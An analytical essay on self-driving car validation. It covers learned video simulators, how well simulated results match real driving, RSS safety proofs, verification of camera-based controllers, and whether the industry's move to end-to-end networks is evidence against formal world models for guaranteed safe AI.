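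NVIDIA has published the most detail about a learned simulator. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video generator trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. A separate program, AlpaSim, tracks the lanes and represents each road user as a box. At each step, the driving network proposes a path, and AlpaSim's physics and traffic components move the car and the boxes. AlpaSim then draws the lanes and boxes as each camera would see them, and OmniDreams turns these drawings into realistic video. When the researchers painted an unusual object into the first image without adding a box for it, the video often became inconsistent, so they trained another version with some of the boxes removed.

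The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, or 533 milliseconds of video. AlpaSim fixes the paths of the car and the traffic until the next batch. At 25 metres per second, the car travels about 13 metres before it can respond to anything new, which matters in a test of emergency braking.

Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) also takes structured inputs. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. Wayve built GAIA-3 specifically to evaluate driving software, James (2025) reports in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*.

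Learned models have replaced the artist's work more completely than the other parts of the simulator. Waymo and NVIDIA still use an explicit scene, and NVIDIA still calculates the car's motion separately. Tesla may have gone further, since Elluswamy describes one network that generates new video directly from past video and actions.

### How well simulated results match real driving

A simulator can miss failures that would happen on the road, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, or produce failures that would not, which they call a false alarm. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

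Waabi measures the gap by recreating real drives in its simulator and running the same software release in both. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, defines the score as

realism = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

where the distance is between the real path and the simulated one. Waabi scored 99.7 per cent, which Urtasun, the company's founder, calls "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator is faithful. She doesn't specify what the distance is relative to. If it is the length of the drive, a score of 99.7 over 500 metres allows an average error of 1.5 metres, enough to put a truck partly in the next lane. Her examples are lane changes, merges and exits, so they provide little evidence about crashes.

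NVIDIA researchers have published a more informative comparison. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, took 138 real drives through intersections and recreated each in a reconstruction-based simulator. They added 781 drives that they ran only in simulation. For each drive they recorded how close the car came to another vehicle, then estimated the real average as

mean of (F − βG) over the paired drives + mean of βG over the extra drives

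F is the real distance, G the simulated one, and β a weight that depends on how closely the two are related. A simulator that always overstated the distance by half a metre would do no harm, because the error cancels. The correlation ρ between F and G was 0.995. With n paired drives and k extra ones, the best achievable variance of the estimate, as a fraction of its variance with real drives alone, is

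1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

That comes to about 0.16, and Luo and colleagues measured 0.17. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives to get the same precision.

NVIDIA cites this work as evidence that AlpaSim's simulated drives are realistic enough to help with real-world validation. They are realistic enough at least for estimating an average distance with the one driving policy tested. Luo and colleagues say that rare, extreme outcomes need separate study. The correlation can also be too low for simulation to help much, as in their test with a four-legged robot, where it was 0.07.

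Generated images can also change how a network drives. *DecoupleGS* (2026) gave UniAD real images and then simulated versions of the same drives. The average error in UniAD's planned path was 0.76 metres with real images, 0.82 with DecoupleGS's own simulator, 0.94 with HUGSIM and 1.15 with the worst of the four simulators. The simulated images may therefore have caused some of UniAD's crashes in Look's HUGSIM tests. That wouldn't by itself explain the textbook planners' lead, because those planners relied on the same perception.

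A network may produce matching outputs on real and simulated images but use different evidence in each. It might steer correctly on a real road because of the lane markings and on a simulated one because of a flaw in the sky. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked for such differences across three networks and ten image generators. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount, to identify the parts of the image that mattered most. Similar appearance and similar outputs were at best weak signs that the network had relied on the same parts of the real and synthetic images.

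OmniDreams has so far been compared mainly with another simulator, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based one. Across 501 scenes, four driving networks ranked in the same order in both simulators by number of collisions and departures from the road. This result is too limited to support the claim by NVIDIA's researchers that it is direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world. Three of the four networks differed only in their number of cameras, and incidents counted only when the car was within four metres of the path in the original recording.

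The other companies offer less evidence of their simulators' fidelity. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. EVMagz reports that in Wayve's early internal tests, results from GAIA-3 matched real driving more closely, but it gives no figure. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy showed impressive videos but no fidelity measurements.

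### Reactions and crashes missing from the data

In a replay, traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions", as Waymo puts it. Some closed-loop tests have the same problem. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes an AlpaSim competition in which the tested car controlled its own path and received new images, but the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

Learned traffic models don't always react to a car they don't control. In an example from *Beyond Simulation* (2025), a model that controlled every vehicle at a junction sent the test car through without slowing. When the test car instead followed its recorded motion and stopped for a yellow light, the simulated car behind drove into it without reacting. The researchers reduced such errors by training the model on scenes in which it controlled only some of the vehicles.

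That crash was a false alarm. Missing a real crash is more dangerous, and the training data can cause that error. Recorded drives contain many near misses and very few collisions, so a network learns mostly from dangerous situations that ended well, according to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). If every recording of a cyclist swinging out just ahead of a car shows somebody braking or swerving in time, the simulator may generate a narrow escape even when the tested car does nothing.

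*ReSim* (2025) found a similar problem with Vista, an earlier model, which failed to follow a steering command that should have taken the car off the road. *ReSim* added deliberately bad driving from another simulator to the training data, and the newer study adds videos of real accidents. Both additions should help with familiar kinds of crash.

### Can anyone validate the simulator?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in their 2017 RSS paper that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driver. Suppose a company's simulator estimates the on-road crash probability of a driving policy π to within one in a billion. The company then replaces π with a new policy, π′, which has a one in 100 million probability of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The simulator may well not model that reaction, since π never provoked it, and its estimate for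 π′ would then be off by ten times the permitted error.

Closed-loop generation solves part of this problem. In a replay, no one reacts to the odd action, whereas a generative simulator takes it as input and generates a response. A model trained on a wide range of video may also have learned reactions that the company's own cars never recorded. But if no recording shows how people respond to this particular action, the simulated response is a guess, and the model may well generate ordinary, competent driving. Waymo itself warns that driving without a human reveals situations that simulations may "smooth over".

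The published measurements don't test whether a simulator validated with one driving policy stays accurate for a different one. Waabi used the same software in simulation and on the road, and Luo and colleagues used one policy throughout. NVIDIA compared different networks, but only between simulators. A direct test would validate a simulator with one policy, use it to predict the crash rate of a very different policy, and then check that prediction on the road. Tesla relies on a simulator staying accurate across policies whenever it reruns an old failure with new software.

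Still, validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driver only for rare events. For something common, like the average distance to other vehicles, a company can repeat 138 paired drives with π′ to check whether the simulator still works. Those drives would almost certainly not include an event with a probability of one in 100 million. Simulators also remain very useful for finding faults, since engineers can investigate any crash that π′ has in simulation.

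### A crash rate and a theorem

Simulation produces an estimated crash rate. If a car drives N simulated hours without a crash, and the hours are a fair sample, its simulated rate is at most about 3/N per hour at 95 per cent confidence. The bound on its real rate is then

3/N + ε

where ε is the most by which the simulator could understate this driver's real rate. Three billion simulated hours would reduce the first term to one in a billion, and a company with enough computers could run them. More hours don't reduce ε. If the odd action of π′ causes one crash in 100 million hours and the simulator leaves it out, the true rate is ten times the target however long the simulation runs.

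The RSS theorem for one car following another does not rely on sampling. It covers every case its assumptions allow, so it applies to π′ and to future networks, as long as something keeps them within the RSS limits.

In exchange, the theorem guarantees less. If the odd action is a light, needless tap of the brakes and a driver following too closely hits the car from behind, the theorem still holds, but an accurate crash rate would include the crash. RSS therefore solves only part of the problem its inventors raised with simulators.

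RSS and generative simulators both depend on a model of the world that may be wrong. Engineers can read the RSS assumptions and test them one at a time. But a generative simulator's assumptions about how people react are spread across billions of learned weights, so engineers have to infer them from its output.

The change in simulators is more relevant to formal world models than Tesla's deletion of its planning code. The planning code chose the car's actions, while a simulator and a formal world model both represent the real world so that people can decide whether to trust a driving system. Companies have been replacing the hand-built world models in simulators with learned ones. But the hand-built simulators also tested only samples of what could happen, so the learned ones have taken over sampled testing rather than proof.

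## Whether the shift is evidence against formal world models

An observation counts against an idea only if the observation was more likely with the idea wrong than with it right. The idea here is that formal world models are workable, meaning that engineers can build them well enough to support useful safety guarantees for complex AI systems. The observation is that developers of self-driving cars replaced most of their hand-written driving code with networks. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

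odds after = odds before × P(shift if unworkable) / P(shift if workable)

The odds are the probability that formal models are unworkable divided by the probability that they are workable.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that formal models are unworkable, and that the shift had a probability of 0.9 if so. If they think the shift was just as probable if formal models are workable, the ratio is 1 and they should stay at 50 per cent, however dramatic the shift was. If they think its probability in that case was 0.6, the odds that formal models are unworkable rise from 1 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60 per cent. At 0.8, the probability rises only to 53 per cent.

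People who disagree about whether the shift is evidence against formal world models mostly disagree about the probability that it would have happened even if such models worked. *The Bitter Lesson about Self-Driving Cars* argues that version 12 of Tesla's software proved Sutton right, because the networks drive well and improve with more data and computing power. Those results leave that probability open.

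### Driving as a trial of hand-built knowledge

One argument for treating the shift as strong evidence against formal world models is that driving was a favourable case for them. The physics of cars is well understood, legislatures have written down the rules of the road, and engineers build roads to standard designs. Rich companies worked on the problem for years and still kept meeting situations that nobody had written code for. The score of the hand-written planner PDM-Closed fell by more than half in research tests with roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers. If good engineers with large budgets couldn't list everything that happens on a street, they will presumably do worse with a hospital or an economy.

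A formal model also has to meet a stricter standard than a planner. A planner that mishandles one situation in ten thousand may still be good, but a proof gives no protection in a situation its model leaves out. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could hardly get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. He points out that the formal guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its onboard software, not the landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that one proposal involving biology would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

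This is a serious argument, but variety would leave a planner without an answer, whereas it makes a formal model cautious. A planner needs a suitable response to each situation, such as waiting for chickens to cross the road or driving around geese that are standing still. A formal model can cover both with one statement, such as a limit on how fast a bird on the road can walk. A new species needs no new code unless it walks faster than the limit. However, a limit loose enough to cover everything may make the car drive very slowly.

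A real trial of formal models would have measured how cautious a car using them has to be, and the history of planning code contains no such measurement. The closest is Fail2Drive's test of a rule-based guard, in which a learned driver drove too slowly more often with the guard than without it. This gives the pessimists some support, but the test covered only one guard, which used simplified rules and came without a proof.

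The optimists' examples are not much better. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, but adding three springs to the simulation made it accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. As the post acknowledges, though, nobody certified how inaccurate the springs could be. The robot is evidence that a simple model can be accurate enough to play well, which is a lower standard than a proof requires.

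### What the deleted code was for

People who think the shift is irrelevant point out that the deleted code chose the car's actions and, as far as outsiders know, carried no safety proof. They can add that guaranteed safe AI was designed for AI systems nobody can interpret. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, explained in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the formal world model is separate from the AI system it helps to check.

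The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, then worked through a driving example. A black-box network trained on a lot of driving proposes pressing the accelerator and turning the wheel by a certain amount. A separate model based on Newtonian physics predicts the next few moments. A verifier checks the prediction against the safety specification, and if the proposal fails, the car slows down or pulls over. In this design, replacing 300,000 lines of C++ with a network changes the source of the proposals but leaves the physics model, the specification and the verifier the same.

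On this view, companies would want the best available driver whether or not formal models worked, so the shift had a high and roughly equal probability either way. The shift could even count slightly in favour of formal models, because a reliable formal check would make an unreadable driver safer to use and give companies one less reason to keep readable code. But this applies only if companies had such checks when they switched, and there is little public sign that they did.

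The irrelevance argument seems right about the planning code but is less convincing about what came afterwards. Mobileye published RSS in 2017, and a proof limiting what a driving system may do should have become more valuable as those systems became harder to interpret. Yet few companies say they rely on one.

### Indirect evidence in what companies do now

A more careful case against formal models therefore rests on three facts about how companies build and defend their new systems: end-to-end training removes interfaces that proofs could use, companies defend their cars mainly with statistics, and the explicit rules that remain are narrow.

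*Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) explains why interfaces matter. It favours formal methods but reports that existing verification methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception. It suggests breaking the proof into parts using contracts, which state what a component may assume and what it must then deliver. For example, perception might have to report distances to within a metre as long as there is no fog, and the planner might have to avoid collisions as long as those distances are right to within a metre. Engineers could then check each part separately. If a network instead passes unreadable vectors from layer to layer, there is no distance to specify in a contract.

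If formal methods had been close to working, companies would probably have been more reluctant to give up these interfaces. But many companies and researchers gave up less than the label "end-to-end" suggests. Waymo, for example, keeps explicit objects and lanes partly for safety checks, which is evidence for formal models.

The use of statistics is harder to interpret. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) called a purely statistical approach to certifying self-driving cars intractable and warned that fully autonomous systems might never reach the road if it were the only approach. Waymo (2026) has since reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. A company with figures like these has little commercial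 reason to pay for a proof, even if one is feasible, so it would probably rely on statistics whether or not formal models work.

Fulton and colleagues were still partly right. A purely statistical safety case has to start again whenever the software changes, and Waymo's total mileage presumably covers many versions. A 94 per cent reduction in serious crashes makes them only about 17 times rarer, while the inventors of RSS wanted a thousandfold improvement. Waymo has also driven less than 1 per cent of the miles they thought a company would need to demonstrate that improvement.

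The rules that survive are narrow. The self-driving company Aurora makes its learned driver comply with the parts of the traffic code that every driver must always obey, but says the code can't determine how quickly a driver should slow down after being cut off. Even a rule that looks absolute may have exceptions. Ben Goldhaber, another author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, told The Cognitive Revolution that a car should hardly ever cross a double yellow line but should do so to avoid a person in the road.

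Steve Omohundro, a third author, thinks that public trust in self-driving cars will require formal models at many levels. His list of dangers includes several that a safe-distance formula does not address: thieves taking over cars to steal their catalytic converters, criminals selling insurance fraud, and attackers causing many crashes at once to overwhelm the emergency services.

Engineers do use richer formal descriptions of traffic, but for testing. Fremont and colleagues wrote a short program in Scenic, a language for describing scenes, about a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. The pedestrian sets off after 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 metres, stops for 1 to 3 seconds and continues. Software drew more than a thousand cases from these ranges, simulated a real self-driving system in each, and found several dozen safety violations. The researchers then staged some of the cases on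 a test track with a real car and a robotic dummy, and the car hit the dummy once. The formal description was good enough to find faults, but ruling them out would require a more complete one.

The narrowness of today's rules is fair evidence against formal world models that people build by hand, but much weaker evidence against models that they build with AI's help. If rich formal models were easy to build, somebody would probably be using one to guarantee safety around pedestrians by now. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which supports such models, concedes that the systems engineers can verify today are too simple and take too much labour, but it predicts that AI tools will change that. Even if AI can write the proofs with little human labour, somebody will still have to establish that a stated limit on pedestrians' behaviour holds on real streets.

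These three facts also shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence, because they all follow from one decision. A company that trains one network from camera to command loses its interfaces, has to rely more on statistics, and has fewer places to apply a rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each fact is 1.2 times as likely if formal models are unworkable. Three independent facts would multiply the odds by 1.73 and raise a 50 per cent belief to 63 per cent. A single observation would raise it only to about 55 per cent, which is probably closer to the truth.

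### Why a proof needs a model of images

The loss of interfaces has a technical consequence that doesn't depend on anybody's commercial choices. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) writes the behaviour of a car that drives from camera images as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(P(sₜ)))

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, such as the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The camera P turns the state into an image, the network C turns the image into a command, and the physics f turns the command into the next state. A proof has to follow every possible state through this loop.

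Engineers can write down f, and they have every weight of C, so a verifier can calculate limits on C's outputs. They have no equation for P, because nobody can write a formula for the image a camera will record thirty metres behind a lorry on a wet evening. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that no established method exists for mathematically modelling the wide range of real images a system might encounter.

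The same distance can produce many images, depending on the sunlight, the rain and the colour of the lorry, so the model has to assign a set of images to each state. If the set is too small, the car will encounter images that the proof didn't cover. Another form of the vacuity problem arises if the set contains every possible arrangement of pixels, because the images allowed when a lorry is directly ahead would then include pictures of an empty road, and no network could pass verification.

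*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced a way around this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. It replaced the camera with a generative network that produced an image from the aircraft's position and heading. The verifier could then work mostly with those two numbers instead of the 128 numbers in the image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* points out that the substitute only has to lead the controller to the same command, not copy the camera pixel by pixel.

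*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the method to a simple form of emergency braking, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away, travelling at up to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the braking force using that estimate and the car's true speed. The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they tried to prove that the car would stop in time from every start in it, whatever images the substitute camera could produce.

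On the greyscale version, the best earlier method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided them all in 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. Most of those crashes were unavoidable, because even full braking would come too late from nearly a third of the possible starting states.

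For colour images, they trained their own substitute camera. Its images vary only with the car's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting, and each condition has a stated range. They decided more than 80 per cent of the cells in 550 hours with a fairly simple perception network, and they estimate that the whole problem would take about 3,600 hours. A larger network that used the attention mechanism common in modern AI measured distance more than twice as accurately but was far harder to verify. In about ten hours of computing, they proved 10 cells safe with the larger network and 120 with the simpler one.

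This is real progress, but on a tiny problem compared with city driving. The scene has one obstacle, no traffic and no turns. Each colour image contains 3,072 numbers, while Fremont and colleagues note that a single camera on a real car can produce millions. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their substitute camera on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces. A proof of this kind for a network like Tesla's seems very distant. This difficulty is better evidence against proving a whole camera-to-command network safe than any company's decision to train one, because it would be the same if every company had kept its old code.

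The work also undermines the assumption, in the inference from driving, that formal world models are hand-built. Akinwande and colleagues' substitute camera is a learned network, and they could use it as a premise in a proof because they built it entirely from operations that a verifier can bound. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes going much further, with agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and build a symbolic version of it for proofs. So even if Sutton is right that learning is the best way to get a model, engineers could still use the learned model in a proof.

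### Checking commands avoids part of the problem

A runtime check can ignore how the network works and judge only its commands. Fulton and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a stop sign. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

Here m is the position of the sign, x the position of the car and v its speed. A is the car's highest acceleration, b its braking rate and ε the time until it can next change its acceleration or braking. If v is 10 metres per second, A is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 metres per second squared and ε is half a second, the car must be at least 20.4 metres from the sign. Engineers can prove that a car that meets this condition never passes the sign, whatever network proposes the commands.

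As with the safe-distance rules, the difficulty is perception. If the system doesn't recognise the stop sign in the camera's pixels, the check has no value for m and lets the car accelerate. Checking commands removes the need to prove anything about the driving network, but the system still needs a trustworthy way to get from pixels to positions.

Fulton and colleagues tried this with a network that learned to play the Atari game Road Runner from the screen. A separate program found dangerous objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures, and a logical monitor blocked unsafe moves. Such matching is harder on a road, where a stop sign may be faded, tilted or behind a branch, than in a game that uses the same few pictures of a coyote every time. The researchers say they had no way to ensure that the matching was reliable.

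The remaining problem is much smaller than the original one, however. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes perception contracts, which Sayan Mitra and his colleagues developed. The researchers prove that a vehicle is safe as long as the errors of its perception network stay within certain bounds, then use statistics to estimate how reliably the network meets them. If the bound for the stop sign is one metre, the check requires a measured distance of 21.4 metres instead of 20.4. Engineers have to measure how often the network is wrong by more than a metre, but they don't have to describe every image of a stop sign. They can also use a map or lidar as a second source.

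The final guarantee is then partly a proof and partly a statistical estimate, and the estimate is only as reliable as the sample of roads it is based on. Dalrymple and colleagues support this approach by noting that engineers can define safety for the whole car, for example as keeping a certain distance from people, even though nobody can define in pixels what a person is.

### Learned perception with explicit planning

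An intermediate design would use networks to perceive the scene and readable code to decide what to do. It applies Sutton's lesson to perception, where the evidence for it is strongest, and keeps the decisions in a form that engineers can analyse. The tests of textbook planners with UniAD's perception suggest that this design needn't make a car drive worse, although newer learned systems have scored higher.

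A planner written to stay within RSS safety limits would rarely propose a path that breaks them, so the car would avoid many of the abrupt stops that occur when a guard enforces those limits on a network trained without them.

The design still loses whatever the object list has no field for, such as how a bird moves its legs. Letting the network learn its own categories would keep that information, but the categories might have no names and could change each time engineers retrained the network. A proof also requires limits on what other people might do next, which good perception doesn't provide. The intermediate design makes it easier to prove things about the decisions, but it doesn't provide the harder part of the world model.

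### Generalising from driving in either direction

The likelihood test also applies to evidence that seems to favour formal models. RSS and similar rules survived the move to learned drivers, but this is weak evidence that richer formal models are workable. A rule about stopping distances needs only a few equations and limits, so it would probably survive even if richer models were hopeless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of its survival is 0.95 if rich formal models are workable and 0.9 if they aren't. Its survival would then raise a 50 per cent belief that they are workable to about 51 per cent.

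Driving is easier to model formally than many other problems. Dangerous events unfold within seconds, a few positions and speeds determine most collisions, and a car in trouble can usually stop. An AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company has no equivalent of a stopping distance. Success with cars would therefore be weak evidence that formal models could work for such systems.

Some problems are easier than driving. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose using AI to translate programs between languages, with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one. The world model for this task consists of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, and no camera is involved. Formal models could succeed at this even if they failed at driving.

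Applications also differ in how much caution they can tolerate. A car that brakes for imaginary dangers annoys its passengers and may cause a crash behind it. David Manheim suggests in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* that an AI system asked about dangerous biology could refuse whenever it was unsure. Under that approach, its rules could produce many false alarms and would not require a full model of the human body. Imprecise limits that would make a car useless might be acceptable there.

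Statistical evidence of safety also doesn't transfer from driving to every other AI system. Human drivers crash often enough for Waymo to compare its record with theirs, and society tolerates some crashes while a company learns. Nobody could collect such a record for an AI system whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe, so there is still reason to want proofs for such systems.

Bridges, which Dalrymple and colleagues cite, are another case to learn from. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Explicit models worked very well for bridges, but a bridge stays in place and engineers can limit its load, so it differs from a general AI system at least as much as a car does.

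One of Dalrymple and colleagues' arguments looks weaker after the experience with cars. Against the objection that the world is too complex to model, they argue that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Learned driving systems cope with complicated traffic, so they presumably contain something like an accurate model of it. But engineers still haven't been able to extract limits from these systems that people could read and use in a proof, so a network may contain an accurate model that is of no use to a verifier.

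### What would separate the views

Further deletions of planning code would be weak evidence, since people on every side of the argument expect them. A failed attempt to use a formal model would be far more informative. Mobileye says RSS forms the basis of its driving policy. If it abandoned RSS because no set of limits was both true of real traffic and loose enough to drive with, that would be strong evidence that traffic is too varied for formal models too, whereas abandoning it to save money would be weak evidence.

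Regulators could find out whether companies lack proofs because they can't produce them or because nobody asks for them. Suppose a regulator required a proof, with listed assumptions, that a car won't hit the vehicle in front or a pedestrian on a crossing. If several companies produced one within a few years and their cars still drove at normal speeds, lack of demand would have been the main reason they had none before. If they could comply only by making their cars drive very slowly, the pessimists' case would be much stronger.

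Crash records could also help. When a car crashes despite following its formal rules, investigators could ask which assumption failed. Sometimes a number will be wrong, as when the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the model allows, and engineers can change it. Other times the model will have no term for what happened, as when a lorry sheds its load. If new kinds of omission kept appearing after hundreds of millions of miles, formal models would be failing in the same way that planning code did. That comparison would no longer hold if omissions became rare and most failures came from wrong numbers.

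The next steps for proofs that start from images are real camera data and larger attention-based networks. If those proofs require more computation than is feasible, engineers will have to settle for checking commands and measuring how often perception is wrong.

The most direct approach would be to test the supporters' bet on AI tools. Researchers could have AI systems write a model of how pedestrians move near traffic, ask human experts to audit it, and compare the model's limits on pedestrian movement with recordings from cities the systems had never used. The model would need to allow for what people in the recordings did and still let a car drive down a busy street at a reasonable speed.
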